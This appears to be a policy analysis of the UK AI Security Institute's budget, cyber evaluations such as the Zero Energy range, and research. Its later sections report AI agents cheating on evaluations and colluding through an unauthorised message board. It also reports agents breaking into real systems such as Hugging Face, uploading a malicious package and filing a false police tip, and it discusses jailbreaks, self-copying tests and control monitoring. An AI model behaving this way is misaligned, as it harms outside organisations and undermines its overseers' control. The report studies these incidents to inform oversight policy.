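On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest test so far of whether an AI model can attack a computer network without human help. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. The institute ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on it.

The institute needs a developer's consent to test any closed model that an ordinary customer cannot buy, though not to test open-weight models. For Zero Energy, it used versions of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which it could not have obtained without OpenAI's help. DSIT reported that by the end of 2025-26 the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers. These agreements are voluntary, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*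 (2026) lists the lack of a legal power among the gaps in British AI policy.

In October 2024 AISI said it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. This limits the number of evaluations, but the institute's timetable then depends on when companies release their models. If three developers finish new models in the same month, the institute needs enough staff to test all three at once or must delay one of the tests.

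The institute then has to decide which risks to test. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence among the subjects the institute covered in its first two years of testing. Each subject needs its own experts, because someone who can judge a laboratory procedure usually can't judge an attack on a network. Covering five subjects, even thinly, may therefore take more staff than covering two well.

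In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyber attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Once a model can complete a test, the test can't distinguish it from a better model, so the institute built a series of harder simulated networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre.

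Many cyber tests contain a deliberate weakness for the model to find. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) used a test without one, called Zero Energy, to see whether a model could still find and exploit a route into a company network. The designers had worked through the likely threats to the network, and its security design had passed a review.

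Experts spent five months building the range, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time, but the two newest models solved it the first time they tried. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (£37) in computing.

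By a rough calculation, building the range cost far more than running a model on it. If five specialists had worked on it for the whole five months, each at £150,000 a year, their labour would have cost £312,500. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's other 11 runs had cost ten times as much as the fastest, the computing for all 12 would still have cost under $6,000, or about £4,500. On these assumptions, the institute spent about seventy times as much on building the range as on testing that model. It can reuse the range for later models, but only until they all solve it, so replacing tests is a regular expense.

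A model's result is easier to interpret when compared with human results. Evaluators can ask experts to attempt the same task with the same tools, then record how many succeed and how long they take. The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Such comparisons become expensive for a large cyber range. Four experts working for four weeks at £1,000 a day would cost £80,000, and four people are too few for a precise average.

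Comparing models with each other is cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls the control model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the range was probably not too easy. But a minister can't learn from this comparison whether a human attacker could have completed the range in a day or a month.

The institute also has to run each model many times, because a model can take a different path on each attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were only 78 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be 0.78¹², or about 5 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence that the true rate is higher than that. It is weaker evidence about other networks, because all the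 runs used the same one.

Deciding how much computing to allow in each run is harder. In work published during 2026, AISI found that raising the limit changes the measured capability of AI agents, and a study with the security company Irregular found that evaluators need a lot of computing to see what recent models can do. If the limit is too low, a test can miss a dangerous ability. To avoid waste, the institute released a tool called optstop, which continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough.

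Staff have to check even successful runs, because a high score may not mean that a model did what the designers intended. In July 2026 AISI found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff have to examine the record of each run, which can be very long when an agent has worked for hours. AISI has built software to help, including Inspect Scout and Transect, but staff still have to decide whether a suspicious result counts.

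Containing the agents under test also adds to the cost. In August 2026 the institute disclosed a cyber evaluation in which it had given agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems, and the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations live and reassessed how it designs them. Several teams worked on these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, before the institute resumed most of its testing.

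Some of that expense will recur. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least five employees, since a week has 168 hours and a civil servant works about 37 of them. At £150,000 each, a single monitoring post costs £750,000 a year. Software can do much of the watching, but the institute would still need people who can stop a run at night.

The Zero Energy results show what the models can do with their cyber safeguards off, and AISI warned that they do not reflect how the models perform in public use. A red team, a group of specialists who look for weaknesses as an attacker would, tests the safeguards by trying to get help that the developer meant to block. The team reports what it finds to the developer and tests again after a fix. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities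 in models before their release. The testing has no fixed end because a developer can change its safeguards without releasing a new model.

A report is most useful to developers if it reaches them before they release a model. Computer Weekly quoted Narayan as saying that the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are in wide use. A company that plans to release a model in three weeks will not wait five months for a new range, so the institute has to build its tests in advance and keep specialists free to run them. Keeping them free can look wasteful when there are few models to test.

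Publication is the last step. The institute issued a blog post and a technical report on Zero Energy, and the findings mattered to others besides the developer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre was urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

Zero Energy was probably part of the evaluations of the latest models that the Cabinet Office had announced seven weeks earlier, on 12 October. The institute had already published a study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on 28 September, and it expects to test frontier models from other companies. The evaluations announced on 12 October were under way before the Budget, so the £120 million did not make them possible. The new money could let the institute run more evaluations at once, or build the next range before models have solved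 the current one.

### Research inside and outside the institute

The institute evaluates the risks that AI models pose and looks for ways to reduce those risks. In March 2025 AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* argued that AI systems were gaining abilities much faster than researchers were finding protections, so the institute should conduct and fund technical research as well as assess risks. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research.

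The institute published a research agenda in May 2025. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists the agenda's subjects, which include cyber and criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence and the science of evaluations. It also notes a growing emphasis on technical solutions. Since then the institute has published work on most of these subjects, and the projects need quite different resources.

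The chemistry and biology team studies whether protections for specialised models work. In October 2026 it tested removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models. This worked without spoiling the models' other abilities, but the protection might not last if someone trained a model further. The same month the team tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool gives less protection than its owner expects. These projects need biologists and people who can train models.

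Two other lines of research concern AI systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them. Alignment research aims to prevent such behaviour. Control research is meant to limit the damage if prevention fails, for example by monitoring an AI agent's work. The institute released ControlArena, a software library for control experiments, in October 2025. By July 2026 a red team was testing the monitors that frontier companies use on their internal systems. That work depends on the companies' cooperation even more than ordinary model testing does, because it examines their internal operations as well as their products.

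Research on how AI influences people has a different kind of cost because it requires many volunteers. The institute's experiments on how chatbots persuade people appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. For another project, it analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to find out what tasks agents perform. Studies like these use far less computing than training a model, but researchers have to recruit participants or collect and clean large amounts of data.

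Research into the science of evaluations can save the institute as much money as it costs. Better statistics let the institute learn the same amount from fewer runs, and better software lets one person check more runs. If a method saves a tenth of the staff time spent on testing, a team of 60 testers gains the equivalent of six or seven more people.

The institute also pays researchers elsewhere. Its largest published programme is the Alignment Project, the £15 million fund described earlier. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said total funding had reached £27 million after new partners joined. If all of it went to those projects, they would receive £450,000 each on average, enough for two or three researchers for a couple of years. Some of the money may be for later rounds, which would lower the average.

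An earlier programme, which funded research on systemic safety (how society can withstand harm from AI), was much smaller. The institute invited applications in October 2024 for grants of up to £200,000 and announced 20 recipients in April 2025, so the grants totalled at most £4 million. The institute has also offered payments for new evaluations and funded the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about automating their own work.

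Grants let the institute spend money quickly and draw on people who would never join the civil service. But they give it less control, and a two-year university project cannot help with a model released next month. When HM Treasury announced the £120 million, it did not mention grants or say how much should go to research. Funding a second Alignment Project of the same size entirely from the increase would use almost a quarter of it.

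### How a test becomes a standard

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan promised that the institute would publish an initial view that afternoon of where the government wanted progress on technical standards. AISI published this view as *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper follows Burnham's commitment at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

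The institute is mainly concerned that companies' practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems have fallen behind the systems' abilities. It focuses particularly on risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. This shifts the emphasis away from pre-deployment testing, because a developer may use a model internally for months before the institute examines it. If the danger can arise during those months, a standard has to cover how the company secures and supervises a model from the start, as well as how it tests the finished product.

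The institute intends to work on best practice with developers and others rather than impose requirements. This work could later inform formal standards. Best practice is what experienced organisations agree works well, and they can revise it whenever they learn something new. A formal standard changes more slowly because a recognised standards body has to approve the text, usually after a long consultation.

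The institute has encouraged other organisations to adopt its testing methods by giving away its software. Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, is free for anyone to use and alter, and DSIT called it an international reference point. AI safety charities abroad have adopted the institute's tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which explains the system it spent two years building. A researcher can use one part of it, and another country's institute could use all five layers as a plan for its own platform.

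Evaluators who use the same software can still get different results, so they also need to test the same systems and compare their methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, does some of this work. Its members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025 and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue describing international best practice.

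Zero Energy shows why agreement is difficult. To repeat the test, another institute would need to know how many runs to give each model, how much computing to allow, which tools to provide and what counts as solving the range. A standard could specify all of those but not the network itself, because a developer could train a model on the published design, and the model would then score well without being better at attacking networks. A useful standard would have to give rules for designing a range and leave evaluators to build their own in private.

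After that, a standards body has to take up the method. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helps organisations take part in standard-setting, describes the European process for AI cyber security. A standards body issues a technical specification, which the European Norm Adoption Process then turns into a European standard. Government, industry, researchers and standards bodies all have a role. Buyers can then ask for the standard in contracts, and governments can refer to it in law, but companies are otherwise free to ignore it.

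This is the cheapest of the Treasury's three purposes. A team of ten specialists at £150,000 each, with £500,000 for travel and meetings, would cost £2 million a year. If the £120 million is spread equally over three years, that is 5 per cent of the yearly increase. More spending would do little to speed up the process, because other countries and companies have to agree.

Checking whether companies follow a standard could cost more. On 30 November, in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham called for independent experts to verify that developers are managing risks effectively, and suggested they might work inside the companies' laboratories. If the institute had to place four of its specialists in each of five companies, the 20 specialists would cost £3 million a year. The institute would also have 20 fewer people for its own testing unless it could hire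 replacements.

### Staff, computing and other costs

The institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026. The team appears to have grown by about 70 people in 22 months, or about 38 a year, though both headcounts are minimums and may not cover exactly the same jobs. In October 2026 Narayan still said the institute had over a hundred technical experts.

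Salaries for these specialists account for only part of the budget. If each cost £150,000, a technical team of 100 would cost £15 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million planned for 2025-26. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, contractors, grants and secure premises.

The £150,000 used in these examples is an assumption, based on a salary of about £105,000 plus the employer's national insurance and pension contributions. The institute pays less than private companies, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has still brought top technical talent into government. Some people accept less pay because they believe in the work or because few other employers can offer similar work. These reasons may be enough to recruit the first hundred specialists but not the second hundred.

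The institute needs computing to use developers' models through their own services, to run the servers that make up a simulated network, and to study or retrain open-weight models, which requires specialised processors. Some of this may cost it nothing, if a developer waives its usual charges or the institute uses public supercomputers. A demanding cyber test can be cheap, as the $50 run shows, but experiments that train models, or repeat a long task thousands of times to measure rare behaviour, can cost far more.

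Contractors do work that doesn't justify a permanent post. The institute might need a specialist in power-station controls for three months, or a firm to recruit two thousand volunteers. Contractors usually cost more per day than employees, but the institute can stop paying them when the job ends. Hiring them also lets the institute use money that it can't yet spend on permanent staff.

### An illustrative annual budget

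The following budget is an illustration, not the institute's real one. It compares the planned £60 million a year with £100 million, the yearly budget if the extra £120 million is spread evenly over three years. In it, technical staff cost £150,000 each and other staff £80,000.

| £ million a year | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff (120, then 240) | 18 | 36 |
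| Other staff (100, then 125) | 8 | 10 |
| Computing | 14 | 28 |
| Contractors and outside experts | 6 | 8 |
| Grants | 10 | 12 |
| Premises, security and travel | 4 | 6 |
| *Total* | *60* | *100* |

Suppose that half of the technical staff and computing go to testing, and that a full evaluation of one model takes three people a year and £350,000 of computing. Before the increase, 60 testers and £7 million of computing allow 20 evaluations a year. Afterwards, 120 testers and £14 million allow 40. The number of evaluations doubles while the budget grows by only two-thirds, because grants and support costs grow more slowly.

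That result depends on the institute finding both the people and the computing. The table shows what happens if it cannot.

| Case | Technical staff | Computing per evaluation | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 120 | £350,000 | 20 |
| After the increase, as planned | 240 | £350,000 | 40 |
| The institute can recruit only 30 more people | 150 | £350,000 | 25 |
| Each technical employee costs £200,000 | 180 | £350,000 | 30 |
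| Computing needs double | 240 | £700,000 | 20 |
| Computing needs double and the institute hires fewer testers | 201 | £700,000 | 27 |

If recruitment stops at 150, the institute completes only five more evaluations than before, although it has bought enough computing for 40. It also leaves £13.5 million of its staff budget unspent. Higher pay might solve the problem, but if every technical employee then costs £200,000, the same £36 million pays for 180 people instead of 240.

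If better tests need twice as much computing, £14 million will pay for only 20 evaluations, no more than before the increase, and half of the testers will have nothing to run. The institute would do better to employ 81 testers instead of 120 and spend the savings on computing, which would allow 27 evaluations. These would also be more informative than the cheaper ones, so running fewer of them would not necessarily be worse value.

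The institute's growth so far suggests that recruitment is the more likely obstacle. At its growth rate so far of 38 people a year, it would need just over three years to add 120 technical staff. If it had 120 technical staff in April 2027 and added 38 a year, it would average 177 over the next three years, enough for about 29 evaluations a year instead of 40. In the first year it would spend £15 million less on technical staff than the illustration allows.

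The past hiring rate may be a poor guide, however. The institute may have hired 38 people a year because it couldn't afford more, not because it ran out of good candidates. If so, a larger budget would by itself speed up recruitment. If candidates are scarce, ministers could let the budget rise gradually over the three years, or the institute could spend more on grants and contractors at first and move the money to permanent staff as they arrive. Grants would only partly help, because universities would be recruiting from the same small group of specialists.

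## Testing the claim that AI risks grow with capability and use

The government justifies the £120 million partly by arguing that AI is becoming riskier as it improves and spreads. If that were wrong, the £60 million a year already planned for the institute might have been enough. Tests in 2025 and 2026 show that AI models are rapidly getting better at tasks that could cause serious harm. It is harder to establish how much harm will follow, because that also depends on how well companies control their models and how well everyone else defends against them.

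### What the government said

HM Treasury warned on Budget day that AI posed risks to online safety and national security, Koopman reported in City AM. Searches did not find the Budget's own sentence saying that these risks grow, but the Cabinet Office had used similar language on 12 October 2026, when it wrote that it was preparing for AI's risks and opportunities "as AI becomes more capable and used more widely".

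Strictly, that sentence is about preparation, not whether the risks are rising. Narayan went further in the same notice, warning that the consequences of failures or malicious use "could become far more serious" as systems grow more powerful and act more independently. But that warning is about how bad an incident could be, not how often incidents happen.

The wording combines the claim that a more capable model is more dangerous, even if the number of users stays the same, with the claim that wider use makes AI more dangerous, even if the models stop improving. Either could be true without the other. A very capable model that only twenty researchers can use may do no harm, while a mediocre one can do a lot of harm if criminals use it against thousands of poorly protected businesses.

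Better safeguards could stop a more capable model from helping an attacker, and better defences could make the attack fail even if the model did help. Slower adoption would limit how many people can misuse AI and how many systems depend on it. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers, so a gain in capability does not automatically favour one side.

Better security can more than offset an increase in attacks. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year on a group of companies, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs £500,000. The yearly damage is £10 million (1,000 × 0.02 × £500,000). If AI lets the criminals make three times as many attacks and nothing else changes, the damage rises to £30 million. If the companies also improve their security so that only 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, the damage falls to £7.5 million.

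The government's claim is hard to test with one kind of evidence, because laboratory evaluations measure only what a model can do. Incident records show what actually happened, which also depends on safeguards, defences and luck.

### What the institute's tests show about capability

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is the broadest public source on this question. It combines results from two years of testing that began in November 2023. In cyber security, models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of human experience.

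The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year and eight in two years, for example from one hour to a full working day.

The trend was similar in other subjects. Models succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time on software tasks of about an hour, compared with less than 5 per cent in late 2023. In tests of skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. People without training were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virus experiment with a model's help as with the internet alone.

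Some of these results are closer to real harm than others. A model that completes a cyber task has carried out the attack itself, at least in a simulation, whereas someone with a workable laboratory plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The self-copying tests measured separate steps under controlled conditions, so a high score does not mean a model could copy itself out of a company's computers and keep running elsewhere.

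The 2026 cyber evaluations are more demanding than the earlier ones. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. By December, two OpenAI models had solved the harder Zero Energy range.

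The change between April and December is large, but it can't be expressed as a growth rate because the two ranges differ. The Last Ones had no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the April result did not show that a model could defeat a well-defended company. Zero Energy, whose design was reviewed, is better evidence about defended networks, but it is only one network, and the models attacked it with their cyber safeguards off.

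Test scores can also be too low if evaluators allow too little computing power, a risk the institute stressed in July, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If evaluators give newer models more computing power than older ones had, some of the apparent improvement comes from the larger allowance, which makes comparisons over time difficult. However, a real attacker can also spend more, so what a model can do with a large computing budget is still relevant to the risk.

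Cheating, which the institute found in its cyber evaluations, can instead make scores too high. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole trend, because models went from failing apprentice-level tasks to completing attacks on entire simulated networks in under three years, and scores improved in subjects as different as biology and software.

Safeguards have also improved. The Trends Report compared how long experts took to find a universal jailbreak for two models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is a method that reliably gets a model to answer forbidden questions, in this case about biological misuse. The experts took about ten minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. But the institute's experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

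Seven hours would deter a casual user but not a determined group with specialist knowledge. The improvement was also limited to certain models and kinds of request, and a developer's safeguards do little once anyone can download and retrain the model. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

### The institute's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, a month after the Budget, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about a risk that test scores measure poorly. AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The directors concluded that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

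They qualified this claim heavily. They introduced it with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", limited it to "the current course" and wrote that it could happen. The passages Burnham read to MPs gave no probability or date. They were also highly uncertain how far AI research would be automated, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

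Some press coverage lost part of that caution. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed to the letter a statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The hearing transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that the Prime Minister said this as his own view, after he had finished reading that passage of the letter. Citing the phrase as a finding by the institute overstates what its directors wrote.

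Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic support the directors' point about automation. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

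Both figures show heavy use of AI in research, but neither measures how much faster research is going. OpenAI put a value on the use of its agents, not on their discoveries. Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models. If AI does a quarter of the work but people still have to check everything it produces, progress may speed up by much less than a quarter.

The letter is more definite about safety methods. The Straits Times quoted the directors as saying that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The methods may still work, but without that evidence nobody can count on better safeguards to offset the risks of more capable models. Better safeguards would justify doing nothing only if they could be relied on to offset those risks.

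De Zoete and Burnikell run the body that had just received the £120 million, so they have an interest in persuading ministers that its work is urgent. Their stated uncertainty makes them more credible, since they would probably have sounded surer if they had written the letter only to win money. The cyber results are easier to check than the forecast, because OpenAI took part in the tests and would have had reason to object if the results were exaggerated. The directors' view about control is an informed judgement, and a minister should give it less weight than the measurements.

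### When models under test broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI agents in one such test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

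METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them, or 58 per cent, joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. No human attacker had told them to target Hugging Face.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. According to its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where others could have downloaded it.

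Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It didn't think the models' belief in what they were told fully explained their actions. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Other developers had similar problems, so one company's carelessness can't explain the pattern. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered a real company's systems during a test. Google confirmed comparable cases in September, according to The Indian Express. In the same period, agents in the AI Security Institute's own evaluation acted against real people and systems.

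These incidents are strong evidence that capable agents can cause real damage when someone fails to contain them. An older model that tried to attack Hugging Face would probably have failed, so the gain in ability mattered. The incidents do not show how often such behaviour occurs, because the companies ran many tests and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many. Hacking tests also encourage a model to break into systems, unlike ordinary office work.

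Less capable models can also cause trouble. Fortune reported in October that during one of Anthropic's July 2026 tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Filling in a web form takes little skill, but the model needed access to the live internet to do it. The way people connect a model to the world can therefore matter more than its test scores.

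Developers can reverse that kind of exposure. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and afterwards ran frontier training without live internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These steps should make a repeat of the summer's incidents less likely even as models improve. They won't help a customer who wants an agent for its internet access.

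### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Criminals' use of AI tests the claim about wider use more directly. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

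Six days later, in the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. November's total was therefore more than six times the monthly average from May to October.

Burnham did not give the numbers. His description would fit an increase from ten reports in six months to eleven in one month, or from 1,000 to 5,000. He was also counting reports, which can rise because victims become more alert to AI or more willing to contact the authorities. News coverage of AI hacking that autumn probably had some effect of this kind, but it is less likely to explain all of a sixfold rise, especially since the centre had noticed an increase from September onwards.

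It is also hard to decide which attacks count as AI-assisted. Victims see the damage and perhaps some traces of the attack, but rarely whether or how the attacker used AI. Someone who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email has used AI, and so has someone who let an agent run an entire intrusion. Without a fixed definition, November's reports might cover a broader range of attacks than May's.

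Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that forced some of its services offline in late November, The Straits Times reported. The disruption was a real harm, but it does not show whether the attackers would have failed without AI.

Cyber attacks were already increasing before the autumn. Earlier in 2026, the UK Security Minister told the CYBERUK conference that the National Cyber Security Centre had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the year before (*Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). That figure includes all such incidents, whether or not they involved AI. Some of the attacks now attributed to AI would probably have happened anyway.

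The timing of the attacks does fit the spread of capable models. Open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so they should have reached the level Mythos Preview had in April between August and November, when the attacks rose. This could be a coincidence, because many attackers may have used older models that were cheap and good enough.

### Why more attacks need not mean more damage

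According to CyberScoop, the National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but had not given criminals new methods. It also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is the best evidence against a simple link between capability and harm, because the centre sees the attacks and has no obvious reason to play them down.

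An old method can also become a bigger problem when attackers can use it more often. A burglar who tries one door a night may never reach the house with the broken lock, but if he can try a thousand, he will find it. Cheap automation lets attackers try organisations that were previously not worth the effort, such as small charities or local councils. The remedy is still to fix the weakness, but many more organisations now have to do it, and quickly.

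A preventable attack may still succeed if the target lacks the staff to follow good practice, which includes installing updates promptly, limiting who can reach important systems and keeping backups that an intruder cannot delete. Large banks have staff for this, while a school may share one technician with several other schools. The centre's judgement therefore gives the government a reason to fund ordinary cyber security as well as the testing of frontier models. But the judgement applies to attacks seen so far, and the Zero Energy results suggest that the next ones may be harder to stop.

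Records of software flaws show a similar pattern. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. Yet the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

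The number of exploited flaws can rise even when the share exploited stays the same. For 100,000 flaws, 1.4 per cent is 1,400. The 2025 total was below 50,000, so the same percentage would give fewer than 700. If both percentages are accurate, the number of exploited flaws has at least doubled. For that number to stay constant, the share would have had to fall to 0.7 per cent.

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
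|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | Under 50,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Share that attackers exploited | About 1.4% | About 1.4% |
| Implied number of exploited flaws | Under 700 | About 1,400 |

However, somebody found and reported the flaws in these records, often so that the software's maker could fix them. Most were already in the software rather than created by AI, and finding them can make it safer. The Cabinet Office reported that AI helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across public systems in two British government pilots. An attacker running the same search would have found the same potential vulnerabilities to exploit.

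Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the owner repairs it. If defenders find 80 of 100 hidden flaws and repair them all, an attacker has 20 left to find. If they repair only 40 and publish the other 40, the attacker has 60 left, 40 of which are already public. AI speeds up finding flaws more easily than repairing them, because thousands of organisations may need to test an update before installing it.

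### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily use

Two studies from 2026 show the same gap between ability and effects in persuasion as in hacking. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

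The donations make this stronger evidence than a survey, because people can change a survey answer without meaning it, but they lose money when they donate. The donations do not show that AI can manipulate people at will, because someone who talks to a canvasser about a charity knows what the canvasser wants and may be quite willing to give.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a more worrying use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

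The setting made a large difference. An open conversation gives the chatbot time to present evidence and answer objections, while a user who wants help with a recipe or a spreadsheet may rarely raise economic policy and may ignore a passing remark about it. An experiment on one policy can't rule out larger effects on subjects that people know less about, or over several years.

A small effect can still matter if enough people use the product. Suppose the results hold outside the experiment and do not fade. A campaign that held open conversations with 2 per cent of voters would move average opinion by 0.02 × 21, or 0.42 points. A covert campaign would need to reach 42 per cent of voters to do the same. No ordinary campaign could do that, but the owner of a very popular chatbot might. The danger here comes mainly from how widely the system is used and who controls it.

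### Which part of the claim holds

The claim that risks grow with capability is well supported. In cyber security, models now complete whole attacks that they could not finish two years earlier, and this holds across several developers and types of task. The evidence on biology and loss of control also supports it, but less directly. Safeguards have improved, but the institute can still get past them.

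The claim that risks grow with wider use is correct but vague about how much they grow. More attackers are using AI, and reports to the National Cyber Security Centre rose sharply, but nobody has published the figures needed to say how much extra damage this caused. If organisations had followed the centre's advice, most of the attacks would have failed, and the same rise in AI use would have done much less harm.

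Slower adoption is unlikely to provide the offset, because the government wants faster adoption. HM Treasury argued in its October announcement that stronger security would "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham answered the institute's letter by saying that people must keep control of AI, but he did not call for them to use less of it. If use grows as the government intends, safeguards and defences will have to improve at least as fast to keep the harm from rising.

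How much the £120 million reduces harm depends partly on other spending. The institute can use its evaluations to tell ministers which abilities are arriving and how well safeguards hold, and its findings can help developers strengthen those safeguards, but it can't install security updates in places such as hospitals. The Budget package also included £194 million for the vulnerability centre, the Cyber Shield, public-sector cyber security and the unit for AI agents that escape control. If those programmes worked badly, the damage would still increase, however accurately the institute measured the growing risk.

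## Whether more money is enough without legal powers

The £120 million can pay for more tests of AI models, but it does not give the AI Security Institute the right to carry them out. The institute cannot compel developers to share models or information, or stop a release, unless Parliament gives it those powers.

### What the institute cannot do at any budget

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally until June and then puts it on sale. A serious flaw is easiest to fix before June, but the institute needs the company's consent to test the model during that period. After that, the institute can buy access, but a customer's account has the safeguards switched on, so the institute would have to get past them to measure what the model can do without them.

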